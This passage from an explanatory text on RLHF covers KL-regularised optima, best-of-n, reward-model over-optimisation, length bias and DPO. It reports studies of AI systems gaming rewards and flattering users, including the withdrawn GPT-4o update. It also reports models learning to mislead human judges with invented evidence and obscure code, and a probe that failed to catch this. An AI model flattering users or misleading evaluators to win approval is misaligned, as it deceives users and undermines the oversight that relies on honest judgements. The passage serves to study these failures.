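π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(score/β), then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same formula.

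The formula follows from the update described above. Subtracting the penalty from a response's reward gives its penalized score, r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If one response has a higher penalized score than the others, training makes it more probable, which increases its penalty and lowers that score. This stops when every response has the same penalized score, because then none is above the baseline. Setting the penalized score equal to a constant and solving for π gives the formula.

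For the three responses with scores of 0, 1 and 2, it gives these results:

| Policy | First response (score 0) | Second response (score 1) | Third response (score 2) | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

With β = 1, the three products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478. Dividing each by their total, 2.793, gives the second row. The objective for this policy is its average reward minus its penalty, 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03. The reference model has no penalty, but its objective is only 0.70. A policy that always gave the third response would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, so its objective would be 0.39.

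The reference model still has a large influence at β = 1. If it had given the three responses equal probabilities, the optimum would have been 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Because it gives a higher probability to the first response, the third has a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.67. If all the scores had been equal, the optimum would have been the reference model itself. If the reference model gave a response a probability of zero, the optimal policy would never produce it, whatever its score.

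The scores determine how much the odds change. Under the reference model, the first response is 2.5 times as likely as the third. The third response scores 2 points higher, which multiplies its relative odds by e², or about 7.4, and makes it 3 times as likely as the first. Halving β squares that multiplier to about 55, and the third response becomes 22 times as likely. Adding a constant to all three scores would leave the probabilities unchanged, because it would multiply every product by the same amount and cancel in the division.

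Nobody can calculate this optimum for a real language model, because Z would require a score for every possible response. Reinforcement learning moves towards it by trial and error and usually stops well short. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 in the Anthropic project described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty came to less than 0.1 points of score, and they suspect that they could have left it out. If training had reached the optimum for that weight, a response that scored 0.01 points higher than another would have had its odds relative to that other response multiplied by about 22,000. So the penalty can't have done much to keep their policy near its starting point, and the limited amount of training presumably did more.

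### How far best-of-n moves the model

Best-of-n doesn't change any parameters, but it does change which responses users see, so its output also has a KL divergence from the original model. The standard estimate is

KL ≈ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84.

The estimate comes from how best-of-n changes each response's probability. A response that outscores a fraction u of what the model writes is chosen only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). With 16 samples, the highest-scoring responses become 16 times as likely, and a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only responses in roughly the top 17% become more likely. Averaging the logarithm of the multiplier over the chosen responses gives the estimate.

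Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In one of their examples, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better one almost every time, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper bound in a different way. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice among its n samples, which is a reasonable assumption for frog stories but not for one-word answers. In the three-response example, best-of-16 picks the third response 97% of the time, and the true divergence is 1.47, while the formula gives 1.84.

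Best-of-n raises the average score considerably for how far it diverges from the original model. Best-of-4 on the same example gives the three responses probabilities of 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, an average score of 1.53 and a divergence of 0.56. No policy with that divergence could average more than about 1.55. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n achieved a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning in practice therefore probably falls some way short of the exact optimum, which has the best possible trade-off between average score and divergence. The advantage of reinforcement learning over best-of-n is that the finished policy writes only one response for each prompt.

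### Why developers collect new comparisons

As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the comparisons used to train the reward model become outdated because they cover responses the policy no longer writes. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem at Anthropic. Their reward models became less reliable as scores rose, which they attributed to a lack of high-scoring responses in the training data. To fix this, they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers chat with it, choosing between two responses at each turn. They then added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks, training a new policy each time instead of continuing with the last one.

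The helpfulness comparisons came in three batches. About 44,000 were between responses from the initial model, which had learned to behave as if its prompt contained examples of good conversations. Another 52,000 came from rejection sampling, usually the best of 16, and 22,000 came from the weekly policies. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the first batch, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. The later comparisons were harder because good responses are harder to tell apart, but the reward model needed them to keep improving the policy.

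To test whether the new comparisons were better and not just more numerous, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings. One used a reward model trained on the 44,000 initial comparisons, and the other used a reward model trained on about 15,000 from each batch, for a roughly equal total. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for mixing in comparisons of better responses, but a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, so the result doesn't show how much the weekly policies contributed. The researchers also think their crowdworkers improved during the project, so more careful judging may explain some of the gain.

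A weakness of the method is that people can compare only what the policy writes, so they may never see an excellent kind of response that the policy almost never produces. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so Bai and colleagues used several versions of the policy to keep the comparisons diverse. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticizes the usual procedure for relying on the policy's own randomness to produce anything new.

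### What recent recipes do

Developers still rarely run RLHF in a single pass and usually keep updating the comparisons and the reward models, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026). Few companies publish the details, but *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

Meta's team produced 15 versions of its model, starting in January 2024. For each version, annotators compared responses in recent conversations by how engaging they were, and the team trained new reward models on their choices. The team first used the scores for rejection sampling, in which a model wrote several responses to a user's message and the highest-scoring one went into the fine-tuning data if it passed a fixed threshold. Some of these responses came from a model with 405 billion parameters, although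 the version users talked to had 70 billion. After fine-tuning, the team used a small round of DPO to correct urgent problems with safety and style, and then used the scores again for reinforcement learning.

For that final stage, Nie and colleagues first used a form of DPO on newly sampled responses and later switched to a variant of GRPO because it led to more engagement in tests with users. They chose prompts on which the policy's responses scored badly or varied widely in score. The second criterion fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a policy learns faster when the reward model's scores are spread out. Unusually, their reference model was a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints. Because this average followed the policy, the penalty limited how fast the policy moved more than how far it could go in total. After one version scored unusually well with the reward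 model but failed to engage users more, they also decided that a new version's responses should outscore the old version's no more than 65% of the time.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Randomised tests on real users are stronger evidence than a benchmark. But each version changed many things at once, so the results can't show how much of the increase came from the new comparisons. Engagement is also a questionable target, since it can conflict with users' interests.

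The recipe for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 Instruct, from 2025, avoids repeatedly collecting human comparisons. In its reinforcement learning stage, programs or a language model score Olmo's responses directly, so there is no reward model that would need new comparisons. But a language model can also misjudge unfamiliar responses.

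## What goes wrong when the score is optimised too hard

Optimising responses for a reward model's score usually improves them at first. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the quality people care about levels off and then falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in RLHF, DPO and selection among samples, so the problem is not specific to one training algorithm.

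### Why a high score selects for errors

A response's score is its quality plus the reward model's error. Suppose the two are unrelated and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. A developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that response scores 2.5 points above the mean, but only 1.25 points of that is quality. The rest is error, because the highest-scoring response is usually both better than average and overrated. Picking the response with the highest true quality would have gained 1.77 points of quality.

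*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general rule that the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by V_q/(V_q + V_e), where V_q is the variance of quality and V_e is the variance of the error. Under these assumptions, selecting harder always raises expected quality, but by less than it raises the score.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as responses become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is better. The policy then writes answers longer than any the judges saw, at lengths where extra text adds nothing. They had seen policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

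### The gold model experiment

Tracing how quality changes during optimisation takes a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as a stand-in for people. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the true quality of a response.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

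They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. These curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets how much quality the policy gains at first, and β sets how fast the errors offset that gain.

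With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n is 0.75 at d = 1, which takes about 6 samples per prompt. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 samples. It falls back to 0.75 at d = 3, which takes about 22,000 samples, and reaches zero at d = 4.

In general, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak. For reinforcement learning, the formula puts that point at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, so the decline is gentler. (The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

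Gao and colleagues chose the formulas after looking at their data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, and its predictions held when they then tested it with up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models reached higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of reward model, while β shrank as the size grew. A larger reward model therefore gave about the same early improvement, but the policy could be optimised further before the reward model's errors outweighed the gains.

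More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, whereas using four times as many new comparisons raised it substantially.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also about the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model any more than the smaller one.

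Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation across the two methods. The methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

### What the stand-in leaves out

The gold model is a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors. If it does, people would notice a decline in the responses before its scores fell. The gold model's labels also contained no noise, unlike a human contractor's.

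A bigger limitation is that the gold score counts as the truth by definition. If contractors tended to prefer confident nonsense, the gold model trained on their preferences would score it highly, and a policy that produced more of it would count as an improvement. The curves therefore measure only the error that a reward model adds to its labels. They can't measure any difference between the labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

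They also found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each, using up to 8,192 samples per prompt.

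The peak rose in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This means steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 10,000 raises the peak about as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The pattern survived when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. (For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the flattening.)

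Aouad and colleagues also explain the shape of the curves with a simple model in which response quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K from the starting model can then gain at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect scorer. Since √K is d, this fits the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, which rises roughly in proportion to d. A similar limit applies to data, because M comparisons contain limited information about which responses are best. Together, the two limits imply that the divergence worth allowing grows with ln M, so a hundred times as many comparisons justifies only about 4.6 more units of KL.

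This is useful guidance for setting a budget, but Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and never trained a policy. They also used a reward model in place of people, so their rule, like the original curves, was not tested against human judgements.

Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The fit had half the error of a quadratic curve.

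### Length

Long responses are the best-known symptom. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical website. In RLCD, a language model generated each pair from prompts designed to produce a better response and a worse one.

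| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| How often the longer response wins in the comparisons | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The third row comes from sorting responses into bands of 20 tokens and comparing scores within each band before and after PPO. On WebGPT, responses of a given length scored hardly any higher after training, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer ones. The figure for Stack is higher partly because its responses were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

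The last two rows help separate the judges' bias from the reward model's. WebGPT's judges had the weakest preference for longer answers of the three, choosing them only slightly more than half the time. Yet the reward model trained on their choices gave scores that followed length most closely. Much of the bias must therefore have come from the reward model.

Singhal and colleagues traced the reward model's bias towards longer responses to the comparisons it had learned from. The model gave most pairs nearly equal scores, even after several passes through the data. The pairs it did separate clearly were mostly ones in which the longer response had won. When its scores strongly contradicted the judge's preference, it had usually scored the longer response higher. Length is an easy pattern to learn, and harder patterns had little influence on the score.

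The researchers then dropped the reward model and rewarded responses only for being close to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the real reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The reward models therefore did only about as well as the length reward, but the judges were language models standing in for people, and they may favour length too.

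Length doesn't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight samples won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time, even though those responses were longer than the length-trained policy's on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its responses by adding description. Some of that description may have been useful.

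The preference for longer responses also depends on what the judges are looking for, since it reversed in the harmlessness comparisons that Le and colleagues used.

### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five chatbots tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

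"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tests whether human comparisons favour responses that match the user's beliefs. It uses 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which GPT-4 described in terms of 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A model fitted to these features predicted the judge's choice correctly on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a win, though no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

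So the comparisons are somewhat biased. To look for this bias in a reward model, Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. They tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

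Crowdworkers made similar mistakes when choosing between the agreeing response and the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The misconception belonged to an imaginary user, so the crowdworkers were not defending their own beliefs. They had no internet access and may have been unable to tell which response was right. For difficult facts, some of the fault therefore lies with the crowdworkers. They never saw the bare corrections, so it isn't clear whether the 95% figure reflects people's preference for a fuller response or an error that the reward model added.

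Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n selection made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased towards what the user liked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed.

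Recent work strengthens that suspicion. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Its three tests covered giving in to a user's objections, sharing a user's opinions and flattering a user who asks for personal advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine results, by an average of 4.2 points, left one unchanged and lowered the other four. The average change over all nine was only about 0.3 points.

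Instruction fine-tuning had a much larger effect on the personal advice test. The base models scored 41% to 53%, and the fine-tuned ones 74% to 84%. The base models were also fairly sycophantic on the other two tests.

This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, and perhaps not the main one in open models. It is weaker evidence about RLHF with human judges, because all three models were trained with DPO or a variant of it, and other language models supplied Olmo 3's comparisons and many of its demonstrations. If preference training had made those other models sycophantic, Olmo 3 could have become sycophantic by imitating their demonstrations, and this would have been measured as an effect of instruction fine-tuning.

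The comparisons themselves look less biased once we consider whether the user deserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked whether agreeing with the user was appropriate in three preference datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. It is reasonable for a judge to prefer a response that agrees with a correct user, but the reward model may learn from this to reward agreement in general.

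### Convincing judges without being correct

The most worrying possibility is that optimisation makes mistakes harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

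The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using ordinary rewards not designed to encourage deception. For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments and another based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the problem's two simplest tests.

They then recruited 35 people from Upwork for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes for each response, and the programmers had ten minutes. Participants earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

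| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong responses that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Judges approved of more responses after RLHF, but the responses were barely more likely to be correct. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance. From the judges' comments, the researchers concluded that the reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the errors people usually look for. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test the judges wrote.

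Most of the fault here seems to lie in how people judged the responses. People approved of the policy's responses more often, which wouldn't have happened if it had raised its score only by exploiting the reward model's quirks. The programming result is clearer evidence, because it involved no learned reward model. The reward came from two simple tests, which the researchers chose because a pilot study showed that people checked programs in much the same way. The correlation between this reward and a person's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. A reward model that copied these judges perfectly would have had roughly the same weakness.

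Three minutes is a short time to read a 5,000-token passage, and a reader with more time would presumably catch more of the mistakes, but professional labellers also work under time pressure. The models were also small, with fairly narrow training.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by the company's count. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

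OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two public accounts, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and the resulting model was "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes behaviour worse than flattery, including validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good alone. One added a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. ChatGPT's memory of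 earlier conversations also worsened the effects in some cases.

Several kinds of test missed the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and released the model, a decision it now calls wrong.

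The user trial was unlikely to catch this because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which measured much the same thing as the reward OpenAI had just added. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, a more flattering model does better both in training and in the trial. A useful check must have different errors from the reward, and the only such check was the testers' vague unease.

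OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs data. That data is a plausible cause of the sycophancy, but OpenAI hasn't shown how much it contributed. Thumbs data also differs from the comparisons in classic RLHF, because a user who presses thumbs-up is rating a single response to their own message, without guidelines. That user may well be the person least able to judge the response fairly.

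OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. These changes make a bad model easier to notice, but they don't by themselves make the reward more accurate.

### Keeping the policy close

The KL penalty is the standard defence, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty stopped the policy sooner, but at any given distance it raised only the proxy score, widening the gap between the two scores. In their experiments, ending training early would have worked as well, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

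The same limit applies to length. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the average response on WebGPT after PPO fell from 230 tokens to 120. But length still accounted for about 85% of the remaining gain in reward, so the penalty had reduced the amount of optimisation without changing its target. The simulated judges preferred the ordinary policy's responses 55% of the time.

A developer who relies on stopping early can't use the reward model's score to decide when to stop, because the score is still rising at that point. Meta's rough rule, based on one bad experience, is that a new version of its chatbot characters should outscore the old one no more than 65% of the time.

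### Repairing the reward model

If the errors come from the reward model, a developer can train several and combine their scores, for instance by averaging them. In the example with 16 samples, averaging the scores of four reward models with independent errors cuts the variance of the error to a quarter and raises the expected gain in quality from 1.25 points to 1.58, out of a possible 1.77. A more cautious developer can use the lowest of the four scores, so that a response can't score highly just because one reward model overrates it.

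This works only for errors that the reward models don't share. If all four learned to favour length from the same comparisons, their average will favour it just as much. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles and other pessimistic adjustments reduced over-optimisation. In the title of one of these studies, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues say that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

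Developers can also target a known bias directly. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to −0.09, the policy's responses became shorter than the starting model's, and the simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD it hardly changed the correlation.

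Another method added artificial comparisons in which a response written for the prompt beats one written for a different prompt. This weakened the correlation between score and length on all three datasets without lowering accuracy, but the resulting policy did better than the ordinary one only on Stack. Subtracting points for length was the least reliable method. Training failed on two of the datasets, and on the third the responses became shorter but the judges liked them less.

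Correcting for length may also fail to stop over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction for DPO did not reduce it and might have made it worse. One explanation is that when a policy can no longer raise its score through length, it does so through some other error in the scoring.

Changing the reward model's input can partly reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation they gave to Claude 2's reward model with an added exchange in which the user asks for truthful responses and the assistant agrees. Best-of-n selection with this version consistently chose less sycophantic responses. Evidently the reward model could recognise the truth to some extent, but its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect this.

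They also measured how much a better reward model could help. They told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used Claude 2's ordinary reward model to select one response for each. The selected response was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%, the share of prompts for which none of the samples was truthful.

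### Fresh comparisons

If the policy has started padding its answers and people dislike the padding, the next reward model, trained on new comparisons of the policy's responses, can learn to score padded answers lower.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by supposing that a developer splits training into k equal rounds, each with new comparisons and a new reward model. They assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The gain is then

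R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The last term, which totals βd ln k, represents the gain from fresh comparisons. Taken literally, the formula makes the peak k times as high, so ten rounds would bring ten times the improvement. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. They didn't test the formula, but Bai and colleagues' experiment with newer comparisons at Anthropic also suggests that they help.

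New comparisons help only with errors that judges can see. If judges accept wrong answers because they come with invented evidence, collecting more of their comparisons will train the next reward model to score invented evidence highly.

### Helping the judges

Reducing those errors requires improving the judgements themselves. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's opinions or assisting labellers, and Wen and colleagues call for more research on assisting evaluators. A developer could let labellers look things up, which Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers could not do, or have another model point out possible mistakes.

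Giving human judges more time may not stop a policy from learning to mislead people. Wen and colleagues trained their first reward model for the reading task on judgements from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best. The policy trained on those judgements still misled the timed evaluators, and it raised their overall error rate by more than the policy trained on casual votes from Chatbot Arena did. The two reward models differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that careful judging is useless.

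The researchers also failed to detect misleading responses automatically with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input. In earlier work, the probe had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. But it did no better than chance on responses that RLHF had unintentionally made misleading.

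## Preference training without a reward model, and rewards without human comparisons

Some failures of RLHF come from the reward model, and others from the human judgements used to train it. Developers have tried doing without each. DPO trains the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Other methods replace the human comparisons with AI judges or automatic checks.

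### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the formula for the policy that best balances the score against the KL penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Normally a developer has the scores and wants the policy, but Z(x) is too large a sum to calculate. Rafailov and colleagues asked instead which scores would make a given policy the best one. The answer takes three steps:

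1. Divide both sides by π_ref(y|x) and take logarithms. This gives ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y)/β − ln Z(x).
2. Multiply by β and rearrange. This gives r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).
3. Put this score into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both scores contain the same β ln Z(x), and it cancels.

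The usual reward model loss then becomes

loss = −log σ(β ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

where y_w is the winning response and y_l is the losing one. Everything in this loss comes from the policy and the reference model, so a developer can train the policy on comparisons directly, without sampling any responses.

The quantity β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is called the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the best policy for β = 1 changed the three probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The implicit rewards are therefore −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the original scores minus 1.03, and subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't affect any predicted preference. Rafailov and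 colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can match any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, so in principle DPO loses no generality by doing without a separate reward model.

### What a DPO update does

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is 0 and every predicted preference is 50%. Each update makes the winning response more probable and the losing one less probable. The update is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

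A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes to each token can greatly change the probability of the whole response. With β = 0.1, predicting a 73.1% preference for the winner requires multiplying its odds relative to the loser by about 22,000. Making each token of a 200-token winner about 5% more probable is enough.

The loss depends only on how probable the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. If the preferred response becomes half as probable as before and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss still falls. The lost probability must go to other responses, perhaps ones that no judge has seen.

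DPO is much simpler to run than PPO. It needs two networks, the policy and the reference model, while PPO normally also needs a reward model and a value function. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the compared responses as the reference model. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model on the winning responses to bring its output closer to that kind of text.

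In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and replying to single messages. But PPO may have been at a disadvantage, because one of these comparisons used a fairly weak reward model, built on GPT-2 Large (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*).

### Using the implicit reward to judge new responses

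After DPO, a developer can use the implicit reward to score responses that nobody has compared. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested whether it scores them as well as an ordinary reward model does. They trained both from the same language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on the same comparisons.

The implicit reward and the ordinary reward model did equally well on held-out comparisons from the training dataset, where the ordinary model did better in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, it did better in more than 90%. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most across five settings with unfamiliar data. It also did worse when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the responses, by having Llama 3 8B write new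 ones.

A few points of accuracy can matter if the scores go back into training. Lin and colleagues ran DPO on a small model, Gemma 2B, using human-style comparisons. They then had the model write new responses, labelled pairs of them with one of the two reward models, and ran DPO again. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's responses to GPT-4's, after a correction for length.

| Source of the new labels | Before DPO | After first DPO | After one more round | After two more rounds |
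|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The policy also improved when it labelled its own responses, but much less. Zhou and Li found a bigger difference on the benchmark in which each prompt asks for a particular style. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained Tülu 3 8B was right on 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for the best reward model and 50% for guessing. The two models had different training data, so this comparison is less informative than Lin and colleagues' experiment.

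### Sensitivity to wording

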